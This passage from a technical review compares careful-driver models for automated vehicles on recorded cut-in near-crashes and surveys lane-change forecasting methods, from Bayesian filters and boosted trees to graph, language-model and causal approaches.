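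Olleja distinguishes crash avoidance, an immediate response once two vehicles are on a collision path, from conflict avoidance, which keeps them from getting onto that path. The competent and careful driver model performs only crash avoidance, while the Fuzzy Safety Model is intended to do both.

### Replaying 38 near-crashes

Before 2025, apparently no one had tested the two models on recorded emergencies. Olleja and colleagues knew of only one earlier assessment, which used ordinary traffic from highD. They tested the models on cut-in near-crashes from SHRP2, where they could compare each model's braking with the actual driver's.

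Olleja's team built on an earlier master's project by Chau and Liu, which started with 685 events from the SHRP2 database, only three of them crashes. Chau and Liu had time to review 209 near-crashes, so they took the first 209 with complete data. They excluded cut-ins that happened at very low speed, on roads that curved more than slightly, or with comfortable gaps. They also excluded events where the driver steered instead of braking or was distracted, where the target vehicle was visible too briefly to allow a comparison, or where the recording was too poor to use. This left 51 events, but there is no full record of how many each criterion removed. Olleja's team dropped 11 more because the video was unclear or something hid part of the target vehicle, and two because they could not tell when the driver's evasive manoeuvre began, leaving a final sample of 38.

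SHRP2's radar data were patchy, so the team reconstructed each target vehicle's path mainly from the front camera. An annotator drew a box around the vehicle in the video, and software filled in the frames between annotations and calculated the vehicle's position. Where radar data were available, the annotator used them to correct the distance. The team also checked the original video to confirm when the vehicle touched the lane marking.

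The team tested the models in counterfactual simulations, replaying recorded events with the human driver's response replaced. They removed the human's braking by holding the ego vehicle's speed constant from the moment its deceleration first reached 0.2 m/s². They then ran every event with each model driving, and again with no response. The target vehicle followed its recorded path whatever the ego vehicle did.

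If the driver had done nothing, 24 of the 38 events would have ended in a crash. The other 14 would not have, so only those 24 events could show whether a model prevents collisions.

| | Human drivers | Competent and careful driver model | Fuzzy Safety Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braked earlier than the human | – | 7 events | 28 events |
| Braked later, without crashing | – | 24 events | 10 events |
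| Braked later and crashed | – | 3 events | None |
| Did not brake | – | 4 events | None |
| Median difference from the human | – | 0.5 s later | 0.7 s earlier |
| Braked while the target vehicle was still in its own lane | 63% | 35% | 71% |
| Median position of the target vehicle when braking began | 0.23 m short of the marking | 0.24 m past it | 0.30 m short of it |

The timing and position figures for the competent and careful driver model cover only the 34 events in which it braked. It did not brake in the other four, none of which ended in a crash. In three of them, the TTC was above 2 seconds when the model was ready to brake, and it kept rising because the target vehicle was speeding up. In the fourth, the ego vehicle was already passing the target vehicle by the time the model detected the cut-in.

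A median delay of half a second matters at these distances, because at a closing speed of 10 m/s it uses up 5 metres of the gap. The model crashed in three of the 24 events (13 per cent) where doing nothing would have led to a crash. The human drivers had avoided a crash in all three.

### How early the human drivers were

The human results are relevant to the first premise of the argument for early warning, that the signs of a risky lane change appear soon enough to be useful. Most of these drivers braked before the target vehicle had left its lane, so they had some sign to act on, but they did not have much time. In the median event the vehicle was 0.23 metres from the marking, and at a sideways speed of 0.9 m/s it would have reached it a quarter of a second later. This looks more like prompt detection than anticipation, and a quarter of a second is far less than the two or three seconds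 that gentle braking often needs.

SHRP2 probably makes human drivers look less far-sighted than they are, because its software identified near-crashes by searching for signs such as hard braking. A driver who noticed a car closing on a lorry and eased off three seconds early would not have braked hard, so the event might never have entered the database. The 38 events therefore show how drivers respond when they have failed to anticipate a lane change early or have not tried to.

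On the other hand, the 0.2 m/s² threshold is low enough that lifting off the accelerator could count as the start of a response. The researchers also reconstructed only the ego vehicle and the target vehicle, and some drivers may have been reacting to something else. Either could make the drivers seem to respond to the cut-in sooner than they did.

Olleja and colleagues discuss several other biases. Two thirds of the drivers in the sample were under 35, compared with about a third of licensed US drivers, and inexperienced drivers tend to spot hazards more slowly, which makes the human benchmark weaker. The sample also leaves out distracted drivers, and a search for hard braking can miss drivers who never braked. Both omissions make the benchmark stronger. The researchers do not estimate the net effect.

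The crash comparison is also somewhat biased against the models, because the human had avoided a crash in every sampled event. A model that was as good as these drivers but made its mistakes in different events would probably have crashed occasionally. This bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, because only three of the original 685 events were crashes and the competent and careful driver model's delays were too consistent to be due to luck.

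### A lack of urgency and a reaction to drift

The three crashes happened when the target vehicle was moving sideways relatively fast. Olleja and colleagues conclude that the competent and careful driver model has no measure of urgency. It starts to respond when the vehicle passes a fixed position, and its response takes a fixed time. In studies of rear-end emergencies, however, human drivers responded faster when the situation was more urgent. An automated car that only matched this model could crash where an attentive person would not, and an assessor might still approve it.

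The Fuzzy Safety Model has a different problem in that it sometimes brakes too early. It braked more than two seconds before the human in five events, and in one it braked for a vehicle that was still two lanes away. In the median event, though, the target vehicle was almost as close to the lane marking when the model braked as when the humans did. The researchers infer that the model was responding to small sideways movements well before the lane change began. The model also overreacted to sideways wobble in the German motorway recordings.

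This matters for a benchmark too, even if no car runs the model. The researchers give the example of a driver who drifts slightly towards the ego vehicle's lane, carries on for a second or two, and then suddenly cuts in. The Fuzzy Safety Model slows at the first drift, which leaves it more room when the driver cuts in. A careful person might reasonably have ignored the drift and been unable to avoid the crash. An assessor using the model would then call the crash preventable and hold the automated car to a standard that no human could meet.

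A standard stricter than human driving is not necessarily bad, especially if a machine can meet it, but the model passed this hypothetical test by braking for a movement that is usually harmless. Braking this way on the road would annoy passengers and could surprise the driver behind. The simulations could not measure this drawback because they included no following traffic.

For both models, the researchers suggest adding a measure of urgency, such as the target vehicle's sideways speed or the time until it would reach the ego vehicle's path. The speed threshold in Olleja's thesis, described earlier, partly does this. The researchers also point to a model by Engström and colleagues at Waymo, the robotaxi company, in which a driver responds once events differ enough from what the driver expected. Such a model would respond sooner to an abrupt cut-in than to a slow drift. Whichever model regulators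 use, the researchers want them to test it on crashes and near-crashes as well as everyday driving.

### The case for the Fuzzy Safety Model

The JRC researchers thought the regulation lacked a benchmark that took account of how real defensive drivers often slow down a little in case something happens, so they designed the model to provide one. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* (2022) compares it with the two driver models that the regulation then contained and with Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of safe-distance rules from industry. Under RSS, a car brakes once it is too close to another vehicle both lengthways and sideways. In all three alternatives, the simulated driver either does nothing or brakes fully.

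They found that anticipation greatly reduced the number of scenarios in which a collision was unavoidable. They also checked the four models against real traffic and judged the Fuzzy Safety Model the best at classifying scenarios. The proposal to amend Regulation 157 included the model because of these results.

The first finding is persuasive because it follows from the mechanics: a car that starts slowing earlier can avoid more collisions. The results from the 38 near-crashes also support it, since the model avoided a crash in all 24 events where doing nothing would have caused one. The second finding is weaker because the real traffic came from highD, which contains hardly any emergencies, and the researchers were evaluating their own model. The JRC's evidence supports early, mild braking as a way to avoid collisions better than it supports the model as a description of a human driver,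 because neither finding establishes that a careful human would brake as early as the model does.

More recent JRC work relies less on the model's resemblance to a human driver. Vass, Mattas and colleagues (2026) staged cut-ins on a test track to test whether the model could grade preventable scenarios by difficulty. They report that the tests were feasible and that the grading worked. Such grades could help an authority choose a small set of tests that ranges from easy to demanding. For that purpose, the model needs to rank cut-ins by difficulty but does not have to brake at the same moment as a person.

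Another limitation is that the reference models can only brake. Dona, Mattas and colleagues (2026) extended one of the regulation's models so that it could also change lanes to avoid a collision. This made the benchmark more demanding, especially at large speed differences, because braking distance rises with the square of the closing speed. A lane change takes roughly the same time at any closing speed, so the distance it uses rises only in proportion. At 20 m/s, steering may therefore work when braking cannot. But it needs a free lane, and a driver with only a second to decide may not know whether there is one.

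### How simplifying a scenario changes the result

A driver model's output also depends on how the assessor describes the cut-in. Real vehicles change speed and direction throughout a manoeuvre, but assessors usually reduce each event to a few numbers so that they can vary them and run thousands of tests. The method in Regulation 157 assumes that the target vehicle keeps a constant forward speed and moves sideways at a constant rate until it has changed lanes.

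These assumptions can turn a collision into a safe outcome. In the opening example, the competent and careful driver model matches the target vehicle's speed with about 4.5 metres to spare. If the target vehicle in the original recording had braked at 2 m/s² from the crossing onwards, perhaps because of traffic ahead, the same model would have hit it at about 3 m/s. An assessor who replaced those recorded speeds with a constant one would find no collision.

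de Gelder and Op den Camp (2024), in *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems*, measured how much such choices matter. From 2,992 cut-ins in highD, they selected 362 in which the target vehicle was at least 5 per cent slower than the ego vehicle and less than two seconds' travel ahead of it. None of these had come close to a collision. To make them harder, the researchers ran each one ten times, with starting gaps ranging from 2 seconds of travel down to 0.2.

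They tested four ways of driving the ego vehicle: the braking rule implied by the cut-in clause, the competent and careful driver model, RSS and the Fuzzy Safety Model. They scored each run on three separate pass-or-fail tests. A run failed the first if the vehicles collided, the second if the TTC fell below one second, and the third if the brake threat number, which expresses how close a car is to needing all its braking ability, reached 0.8.

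The researchers then repeated the runs with seven simplified versions of each cut-in. One followed the regulation. Others added a constant acceleration or made the target vehicle change lanes instantly, and three used a statistical method to compress the recorded movements into three, four or five numbers. The researchers treated the results from the full recordings as correct and calculated how often each simplified version produced the same failures.

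The choice of simplification significantly affected the results. The size of the effect varied with the scenario type, the driver model and the pass-or-fail test, so no single correction would fix it. Some alternatives reproduced the original results more closely than the regulation's simplification did. De Gelder and Op den Camp still see good reasons to simplify, since nobody can record every cut-in a car might meet, but they want assessors to check each simplification against real recordings first.

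The baseline results also show why a late-braking benchmark is a poor guide to comfortable driving. The competent and careful driver model and the rule based on the cut-in clause both often failed the TTC and brake-threat tests, because they slow down only after the TTC falls below a threshold. The clause-based rule failed much more often than the driver model. A car can therefore meet the legal minimum and still regularly come within a second of hitting the vehicle that cut in.

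### A new regulation for automated driving

A broader UN regulation will cover automated driving systems in general, including fully driverless ones. The UN forum for vehicle rules adopted the text on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). A notice from the United Nations (2026), dated 30 July, gives the countries concerned six months to object to the regulation, provisionally numbered 185. The regulation will take effect in late January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

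The new text still requires an automated car to perform at least as well as a competent human driver, UN News (2026) reports, but it changes how a manufacturer demonstrates this. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the rules require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. They do not prescribe fixed test procedures.

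Manufacturers will have considerable freedom to define the careful driver. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance under which each manufacturer explains how it applies the concept. It may use a reference driver model, an approach based on the car's behaviour, or a combination, and the guidance does not favour any of these options.

Regulation 157 continues alongside the new regulation, so its cut-in formula still matters for lane keeping systems. The UN working party on automated vehicles adopted further amendments to it in September 2026, which GlobalAutoRegs lists as covering safety management and the system's use in more than one territory. For cars approved under the new regulation, a manufacturer will have to justify its own assumption about when a careful driver brakes, a point on which the two existing models differ by roughly a second.

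## How models forecast a lane change

A forecasting model estimates what the target vehicle will do next, whereas the careful-driver models in Regulation 157 determine when to brake. At each instant, the forecasting model gives the probabilities that the target vehicle will keep its lane, move left or move right within a set time, called the prediction horizon. The three probabilities add up to 100 per cent.

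*Robust lane-change intention anticipation under uncertainty based on a recursive Bayesian filtering* (Kılınç, Kleikamp and Viti, 2026) defines this task on the highD dataset, which has 25 frames a second. With a four-second horizon, the correct answer is "left" if the vehicle changes to the left lane at any point in the next 100 frames. A correct answer does not guarantee four seconds of warning, because the lane change may be only half a second away.

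### Late and early cues

Once a lane change begins, models can detect it from the vehicle's sideways speed and acceleration and its position in the lane. To anticipate a lane change, they need earlier cues from the traffic, including a slower vehicle ahead, a faster neighbouring lane and an open gap. These early cues are weaker evidence, because many drivers with a reason to change lanes slow down and stay in their lane.

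Kılınç and colleagues describe each vehicle's situation with up to 28 numbers. Four give its forward and sideways speed and acceleration. The rest give the gap, the speed difference and whether a vehicle is present for each of eight neighbouring positions: ahead and behind in the same lane, and ahead, alongside and behind in each adjacent lane. Data on the vehicles alongside added little, so the researchers mostly used 16 numbers, made up of the four for the vehicle's own motion and the gap and speed difference for each of the other six positions.

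Turn signals and the driver's head and eye movements are not among the 28. *A Dynamic Scene Interaction Reasoning Framework* (Asamoah, Kyem and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2009 study by Doshi and Trivedi in which head and eye movements revealed a lane change earlier than the vehicle's motion did. An ego vehicle can rarely detect these movements from outside the other car.

The simplest forecasting method predicts a lane change whenever a vehicle's sideways speed, a cue that appears late, exceeds a threshold. Kılınç and colleagues tuned such a rule on their training data. It was the least accurate method they tested at horizons of 3 seconds or more, and it fell further behind the others as the horizon grew. Information about surrounding vehicles helped their best model most at those horizons.

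### Updating the forecast

Their own method is a recursive Bayesian filter, which revises the three probabilities with every new frame. Let b<sub>t−1</sub>(j) be the probability of intention j after the previous frame, where j is keep, left or right. After a new observation O<sub>t</sub>, the probability of intention i is

b<sub>t</sub>(i) = (1/Z) × P(O<sub>t</sub> | i) × Σ<sub>j</sub> P(i | j) × b<sub>t−1</sub>(j)

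The sum adjusts the last frame's probabilities for the chance P(i | j) that the intention has since changed from j to i. The researchers estimate these chances from the data. The likelihood, P(O<sub>t</sub> | i), is how probable the observation would be if the intention were i. Dividing by Z makes the three results add up to 100 per cent.

A simplified example has only two possibilities, a lane change or none, and ignores changes of intention between frames. If 2 per cent of vehicles in a certain situation are about to change lanes, the odds of a lane change are 1 to 49. Three independent observations then each multiply the odds by four, because each is four times as likely before a lane change as otherwise.

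| Observations so far | Odds of a lane change | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 to 49 | 2% |
| One | 4 to 49 | 7.5% |
| Two | 16 to 49 | 25% |
| Three | 64 to 49 | 57% |

Together, these observations make a lane change more likely than not, although none is convincing alone. If the next observation is four times as likely when the driver is staying in lane as when the driver is changing lanes, the probability of a lane change drops back to 25 per cent.

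The filter's equation assumes that each observation depends only on the current intention, not on earlier observations. But three consecutive frames of highD cover about a tenth of a second, and the vehicle looks almost the same in all of them. If the second and third observations merely repeat the first, the correct probability is still 7.5 per cent. Kılınç and colleagues acknowledge that the independence assumption is only approximately true, and they recalibrate the filter's output to bring its probabilities closer to the observed frequencies.

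The result also depends on the starting probabilities. The filter works on a short window, usually 0.4 seconds, and starts each one by giving every intention a probability of one third. If each of the three observations were four times as likely before a left change as under either alternative, the filter would give a left change a probability of 97 per cent instead of 57. One third is a reasonable starting probability on a test set full of lane changes, but it is too high for a lane change on a motorway, where most vehicles are staying in their lane at any given moment.

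### Two observation models

The filter needs a way to calculate the likelihood, and Kılınç and colleagues tried two.

A Gaussian mixture model represents the training data for each intention as a combination of bell-shaped distributions. A new observation has a high likelihood under an intention if it lies where that intention's training examples are concentrated. The model works better with a few measurements than with many, because each distribution needs estimates of how much every measurement varies and how it varies with each of the others. Four measurements require 10 such estimates per distribution, and 16 require 136. With a 4-second horizon, the share of correct answers, averaged across the three intentions, was 91.0 per cent using only the vehicle's own motion and 89.8 per cent using all 16 measurements.

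A gradient-boosting machine adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, fitting each new tree to reduce the remaining errors. It handles many measurements and scored about 94.5 per cent on the same test. It gives the probability of each intention given the observation, but the filter uses the likelihood, which is the probability of the observation given each intention. By Bayes' theorem, dividing each of the model's probabilities by that intention's share of the training data gives a number proportional to the likelihood.

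Suppose half the training examples are lane keeping, a quarter are left changes and a quarter are right changes. For a new observation, the trees give probabilities of 60 per cent for a left change, 30 per cent for lane keeping and 10 per cent for a right change. Dividing each probability by that class's share of the training examples gives 2.4, 0.6 and 0.4. The observation is therefore four times as likely before a left change as during lane keeping, which is the same strength of evidence as in the example above.

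### Missing data

A lorry can hide other vehicles from the ego vehicle's sensors. To imitate this, Kılınç and colleagues deleted neighbouring vehicles from the highD data, either at random in each frame or in bursts averaging one second.

The mixture model handles missing measurements exactly, by calculating the likelihood from the remaining ones. The boosted trees need a value for every measurement, so the researchers had to fill in the missing ones. One option was to use highD's values for an empty position, a gap of 250 metres and no speed difference. This makes a hidden car look like open road, which is itself a cue for a lane change. Another option was to repeat the last recorded value.

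Repeating the last value worked best for filling in missing neighbour data. With 80 per cent of the data missing, accuracy at the 4-second horizon fell only from 94.5 to 94.1 per cent, compared with a fall from 94.3 to 92.0 per cent when the gaps were filled with "empty". This is plausible for short interruptions, since a gap between vehicles closing at 3 m/s changes by only 3 metres in a second. Longer interruptions would probably reduce accuracy more.

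The mixture model's accuracy rose from 89.8 to 92.2 per cent when most of the neighbour data was missing. This was more because the model struggled with 16 measurements than because it handled gaps well. When the target vehicle itself disappeared from view, lengthening the model's memory window to 3.2 seconds raised accuracy from roughly 65 to 85 per cent, because the filter could still use frames from before the interruption.

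### Accuracy by horizon

For comparison with a transformer, a type of neural network described below, Kılınç and colleagues used a test set in which half the samples were lane changes, so always answering "keep" would score 50 per cent.

| Horizon | Filter with mixture model | Filter with boosted trees | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 95.1% | 99.5% | – |
| 2 s | 98.0% | 99.2% | – |
| 3 s | 96.6% | 98.6% | 96.7% |
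| 4 s | 91.7% | 95.2% | 92.5% |
| 5 s | 80.0% | 91.8% | 87.8% |
| 6 s | 80.6% | 89.2% | 83.9% |

The boosted version's error rate rises from 1.4 per cent at 3 seconds to 10.8 per cent at 6 seconds. Its lead over the transformer is less certain than it appears in the table, because the transformer's scores come from an earlier paper that probably used a different selection of highD samples.

The filter's recursion adds little to this accuracy. Boosted trees scored about the same without it, whether applied to single frames or to ten frames at once. The filter is more stable, though, switching between answers about a third less often than the ten-frame version. It is also fast, taking about 0.02 milliseconds per frame on a laptop.

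The researchers also measured how early the models predicted lane changes. They counted a lane change as detected only if the model had predicted the correct side at least a given number of seconds before the crossing. For the longest lead times, the share detected was very low, even though they had trained these models with a 6-second horizon. High accuracy at 6 seconds therefore does not mean that the ego vehicle would usually get 6 seconds of warning.

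### Recurrent networks and transformers

Older forecasting methods relied on measurements that researchers chose by hand. In 2013, for example, Kumar and colleagues combined a Bayesian filter with a support vector machine, a classifier that draws boundaries between groups of examples. Recurrent networks and transformers instead learn patterns from the sequence of recent positions and speeds.

A recurrent network processes the sequence one frame at a time and updates a running summary. The usual version, the long short-term memory (LSTM) network, has adjustable gates that control how much of the old summary to keep and how much of the new frame to add. A transformer processes all the frames together. For each frame, it calculates weights, known as attention, that determine how much every other frame contributes. It can therefore link a slight drift now to a brief slowdown two seconds ago without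 passing the information through every frame in between.

Transformers had done well on highD by 2023. *From Correlation to Causation in Lane Change Prediction for Automated Driving* (Manzour, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) lists the results of a model by Gao and colleagues that used one transformer to predict the lane change and another to predict the vehicle's path. Its F1-score was 99.0 per cent one second before the lane change and 91.8 per cent two seconds before. The F1-score combines precision, the share of the model's warnings that were right, with recall, the share of lane changes it predicted.

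A more recent comparison is less favourable to both kinds of network. In *Evolutionary Physics-Informed Temporal Fusion for Lane-Change Intention Prediction*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained several models on the same data and tested them at recording sites excluded from training. They used highD and exiD, a similar set of drone recordings from motorway entries and exits. The table gives the F1-score averaged over the three possible answers.

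| Model | highD, 1 s | highD, 3 s | exiD, 1 s | exiD, 3 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network | 91.6% | 84.3% | 77.0% | 68.8% |
| Transformer | 92.9% | 82.6% | 85.3% | 65.2% |
| Boosted trees with current measurements | 93.6% | 87.6% | 90.0% | 78.2% |
| Boosted trees with trends | 94.3% | 88.3% | 92.0% | 82.1% |
| Trends plus recurrent network | 95.1% | 88.7% | 93.9% | 85.3% |

The transformer performed better than the recurrent network at 1 second but worse at 3. Boosted trees with hand-chosen measurements outperformed both throughout. Shi and colleagues suggest that early cues in the raw sequences are too faint and irregular for a network to learn reliably, particularly when lane changes are rare in the training data.

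That rarity also makes accuracy misleading. At 3 seconds on highD, the transformer was correct 98.6 per cent of the time, but its average F1-score was only 82.6 per cent. Nearly all the samples were lane keeping, which is easy to predict. If 98 vehicles in 100 keep their lane, a model that always predicts lane keeping is 98 per cent accurate but never forecasts a lane change.

### Physics-informed models

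The best model in that comparison is physics-informed, which here means that the researchers calculate physically meaningful quantities and give them to the model. Many earlier models used the current TTC or gap in this way. Shi and colleagues also include how such quantities have been changing. They fit a straight line to the recent values and use its slope to estimate, for example, when the TTC will fall below a danger threshold.

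One of their measures compares how long a gap will last with how long the lane change will take:

feasibility margin = gap lifetime − time to complete the lane change

Suppose a gap in the next lane is 30 metres long and shrinking at 3 m/s, and the driver needs at least 15 metres. The gap will stay long enough for 5 seconds. If the lane change takes 4 seconds, the margin is +1 second, so the move is possible. If the gap is instead shrinking at 5 m/s, it will stay long enough for only 3 seconds, and the margin is −1 second. A model that used only the current gap would treat both situations alike.

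Other measures estimate how much risk the driver would avoid by changing lanes and how closely other vehicles are crowding in from each side. Another group of measures counts reversals, such as a drift followed by a return to the lane centre, which can help distinguish a real lane change from ordinary wobble.

Replacing current values with trends raised the F1-score by less than one percentage point on highD but by two to four and a half points on exiD. Gaps open and close quickly near a slip road, so the trend matters more there. Shi and colleagues removed one group of measures at a time from the full model. On exiD at 3 seconds, removing the feasibility group lowered the score the most, from 85.3 to 82.6 per cent. On highD, no removal lowered the score by as much as one point.

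### Graph models

A lane change depends on several vehicles at once, and which ones matter varies from moment to moment. Graph models represent each vehicle as a node and each relationship between two vehicles as an edge.

The graph model of Asamoah and colleagues, DSiGAT, takes three seconds of motion from up to six vehicles and forecasts the next four seconds for all of them. It connects two vehicles if they are in the same or adjacent lanes and less than 100 metres apart. Each edge carries their gap, sideways offset, speed differences, lane relationship and approximate TTC. The model then updates its numerical summary of each vehicle using its neighbours:

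new summary of i = f(own summary of i + Σ<sub>j</sub> α<sub>ij</sub> × message from j)

The message from vehicle j combines that vehicle's summary with the edge between vehicles i and j. The weights α<sub>ij</sub> add up to one, and the model learns how to set them. For a car catching up with a lorry, the lorry might receive a weight of 0.6 and a vehicle approaching in the next lane 0.4. The function f stands for the network's remaining calculations. DSiGAT repeats this update three times per frame, so a vehicle can also receive information from vehicles it is not directly connected to. It then weights the frames by how informative they are and calculates the three probabilities for each vehicle.

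DSiGAT also forecasts each vehicle's path. It calculates one path for each possible manoeuvre and averages them, weighted by the three probabilities. Training penalises forecasts that place two vehicles less than 2 metres apart. A planner can use these paths to estimate the gap and closing speed at the crossing, which the manoeuvre probabilities alone do not provide.

On highD, the F1-score three seconds before the manoeuvre was 91.2 per cent for left changes and 89.5 per cent for right changes. Asamoah and colleagues also retrained older models on NGSIM recordings from the I-80 freeway in California. Three seconds before a left change, an LSTM scored 79.3 per cent, Gao's transformer model 86.3 per cent and DSiGAT 89.3 per cent.

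These times are measured back from the frame in which the vehicle's lane number changes, when part of the vehicle is normally already over the marking. The researchers also removed many ambiguous cases. They took lane-keeping scenes only from stretches at least five seconds away from any lane change, and excluded vehicles that changed lanes and returned within five seconds, although an ego vehicle also has to deal with hesitant drivers.

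Asamoah and colleagues built their model up in stages to see what each part contributed. The average F1-score was 61.8 per cent when the model used only each vehicle's own history. It rose to 67.7 when they added the surrounding vehicles, 74.6 when they arranged the vehicles as a graph, 80.2 when they described each relationship between vehicles, and 90.5 when they added the remaining parts. This supports the value of traffic cues, but the gains may be somewhat inflated because the stripped-down model did worse than the study's ordinary support vector machine.

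Lu, Zhang and colleagues, in *Dual-View Interaction-Aware Lane Change Prediction for Autonomous Driving*, combine a graph with measures of how safe a driver is likely to feel, such as how long the TTC has been below 2.5 seconds. On highD, their model's precision and recall were about 97 per cent for changes to either side, compared with roughly 85 to 88 per cent for Gao's model. However, each lane-change sample runs from two seconds before the manoeuvre starts to four seconds after, so the model could often detect a lane change already in progress.

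The most informative test in that study used 100 lane changes from each dataset that the researchers hand-picked as safety-critical. In highD, their model correctly predicted 74 per cent of these, compared with 19 per cent when it ran without the safety measures and 10 per cent for Gao's model. Lu and colleagues give no numerical criterion for choosing these cases, so the exact figures deserve caution, but all the models did far worse on them than on ordinary lane changes.

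### Language models and camera-based models

To use a language model, researchers describe the traffic in text, including the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and train the model to output a forecast. The model can also generate a written explanation of its forecast. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2025) built one such model, LC-LLM, which predicts both the manoeuvre and the path. According to Manzour and colleagues, its F1-scores on highD were above 90 per cent in each of the last four seconds before the lane change.

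That is competitive with the specialised models, but a language model's explanation may not reflect what influenced its forecast. It can write that a driver changed lanes because of a slow lorry even if the lorry had little effect on the forecast. Manzour and colleagues point out that LC-LLM does not test how changing an input would affect its answer.

Camera-based models use video of the road instead of a table of positions and speeds. Some first locate the target vehicle in each frame and pass the sequence of positions to a recurrent network. Others process the images directly. In 2019, for instance, Izquierdo and colleagues merged successive frames into one image showing recent movement and classified it with a network designed for images. Later, researchers adapted networks that recognise human actions in video.

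Video can show turn signals and brake lights, which highD lacks. But distances are harder to judge from images, and other vehicles can block the view. Most of the image-based work in Manzour and colleagues' review dates from 2019 to 2022, so that work provides little evidence of what current vision models could do.

### Cause or go-between

Suppose a model relies heavily on the TTC between the target vehicle and the vehicle ahead. A short TTC might directly prompt the driver to pull out, or it might only pass on the effect of a large speed difference. An ordinary model treats the two as separate inputs and cannot distinguish these explanations. Manzour and colleagues built a causal model to do so, in four steps:

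1. They convert the highD measurements into 47 descriptions in words. A TTC between 0 and 4 seconds, for example, becomes "critical".
2. They rule out impossible causes. A future lane change cannot affect current traffic, and TTC cannot cause the gap that goes into it.
3. An algorithm called DECI learns from the data which of the remaining variables affect which others, and how strongly.
4. They set one variable to a new value in the learned model and calculate how the probability of each manoeuvre changes.

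The size of an effect is

effect = P(manoeuvre | do(X = new value)) − P(manoeuvre | do(X = old value))

where "do" means that the researchers set X instead of observing it. The difference matters because some variables influence both the supposed cause and the outcome. Dense traffic, for example, can shorten the TTC and also affect lane changes in other ways. The calculation therefore compares situations with the same traffic density.

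In the learned model, the speed difference and the gap affect time to collision (TTC), which directly affects the manoeuvre. Changing the TTC from "diverging fast" to "critical" raised the probability of a lane change by 45 percentage points. Making the target vehicle much faster than the vehicle ahead, instead of similar in speed, raised it by 38 points. Sideways motion, a late cue, had the largest effect, with a change from "centered" to "moving right" raising the probability by 50 points.

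Manzour and colleagues illustrate the chain with invented numbers for a left lane change. In their example, driving much faster than the vehicle ahead raises the probability of a critical time to collision (TTC) from 18 to 62 per cent, and a critical TTC raises the probability of a left change from 24 to 43 per cent. An explanation of the forecast can then include the speed difference as well as the TTC.

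The researchers checked the main effects by replacing the real variable with a random one, adding a random common cause and repeating the calculation on 80 per cent of the data. The effects vanished in the first test and barely changed in the other two, as they should. But these checks cannot rule out an influence that highD does not record, such as a driver's need to take the next exit, and the researchers do not claim to have established what causes lane changes in the real world.

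The researchers had also partly determined the result in advance by not allowing time to collision (TTC) to affect the speed difference. A more serious problem is that TTC cannot change on its own on a real road, because the gap or the closing speed must change too. The 45-point effect therefore describes how the learned model behaves and does not predict what a driver would do.

### Forecasting before any sideways movement

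Manzour and colleagues also tested how well the causal model forecasts lane changes. They first counted time back from the crossing. In a separate experiment, they trained new models and counted back from just before the vehicle began to move sideways. The table gives the F1-score averaged over the three answers.

| Time beforehand | Counted from the crossing | Counted from the start of sideways movement |
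|---|---|---|
| 0–1 s | 96.3% | 78.5% |
| 1–2 s | 96.0% | 78.1% |
| 2–3 s | 95.4% | 77.9% |
| 3–4 s | 89.3% | 78.3% |
| 4–5 s | 80.9% | 78.0% |

The scores in the middle column are high partly because many of those vehicles were already moving over. Without that clue, the score drops to about 78 per cent, still far above the 33 per cent or so expected from guessing on a test set with equal numbers of each answer. It stays almost level for five seconds and is still 71.6 per cent at seven to eight seconds. The traffic situation therefore offers some early evidence of a lane change, but the evidence hardly improves until the vehicle starts to move over.

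To check that these forecasts did not depend on late cues, the researchers trained another model without sideways speed and acceleration. It scored 78.1 per cent in the last second, almost the same as before.

Shi and colleagues' best model did somewhat better on highD, with F1-scores of 83 per cent for left changes and 84 per cent for right changes at a 3-second horizon. They also count from the start of the manoeuvre, but define that start as the point where the vehicle is already 0.2 metres from the lane centre. A vehicle drifting at 0.3 m/s takes two thirds of a second to move that far, so their model could sometimes use the first sideways movement.

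Comfortable braking depends on the earlier, less accurate forecasts. The worked example with limited jerk needed 3.0 seconds of warning, but the intruding drivers in the Washington near-crashes began moving sideways only about 1.4 seconds before the crossing. The ego vehicle would therefore have to act on a forecast made about 1.6 seconds before the sideways movement began, when the F1-score is closer to 78 per cent than to 96 even for ordinary lane changes.

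## Models trained on risky lane changes

Most of the models described so far learned from ordinary traffic, which contains very few dangerous lane changes. *Data-driven research on vehicles' risky lane-changing manoeuvre* (Chen, 2021) lists the rarity of crash data first among the difficulties of studying them. Models can also learn the wrong patterns from careful drivers, which may be a worse problem than rarity.

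In the opening example, a driver is catching up with a lorry while a fast car, the ego vehicle, approaches from behind in the left lane. A careful driver would see the ego vehicle and wait. In recordings of ordinary traffic, a fast car approaching in the next lane is therefore a sign that a driver will stay in lane, and a model trained on those recordings assigns a lower probability to a lane change. In a risky cut-in, the driver pulls out anyway, perhaps without having looked. The model is then least likely to predict a lane change when one would be most dangerous.

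Abrupt lane changes are also a problem because models score well on highD partly by detecting sideways movement that has already begun, and an abrupt change leaves them less time to detect it.

### The CRASH dataset

Manzour and colleagues, at the University of Alcalá in Spain, built the CRASH dataset in 2025 to supply the missing examples of risky lane changes. They rebuilt the scenes in the CARLA simulator because existing collections of accident videos contain no speeds or positions. The dataset has 50 scenes, with 25 lane changes to each side, all ending in a collision or near-crash. It leaves out safe lane changes because highD already covers them.

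CRASH gives each vehicle's position, speed, acceleration, brake lights and turn signals, along with the gap and TTC to its neighbours. It also gives each lane's density and average speed. A lane's "attraction score" is its average speed divided by its density. If the left lane has 10 vehicles per kilometre moving at 30 m/s and the right lane has 16 moving at 24 m/s, the scores are 3 and 1.5, so a driver in the right lane has a reason to move left.

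The videos contain no measurements, so the researchers had to rebuild the scenes with speeds and distances that looked about right. The collisions and near-crashes imitate real events, but the traffic conditions in the seconds beforehand, which a forecast depends on, are partly estimated.

### From measurements to a graph

The group's model uses 12 cues. Four are the target vehicle's sideways speed, sideways acceleration, lane and position within the lane. Six relate it to nearby vehicles through the time headway to the vehicle ahead (how long the target vehicle would take to reach that vehicle's current position) and five TTCs, with the vehicles ahead in all three lanes and behind in the two adjacent lanes. The last two cues are the lane with the highest attraction score and the lane with the largest gap in front.

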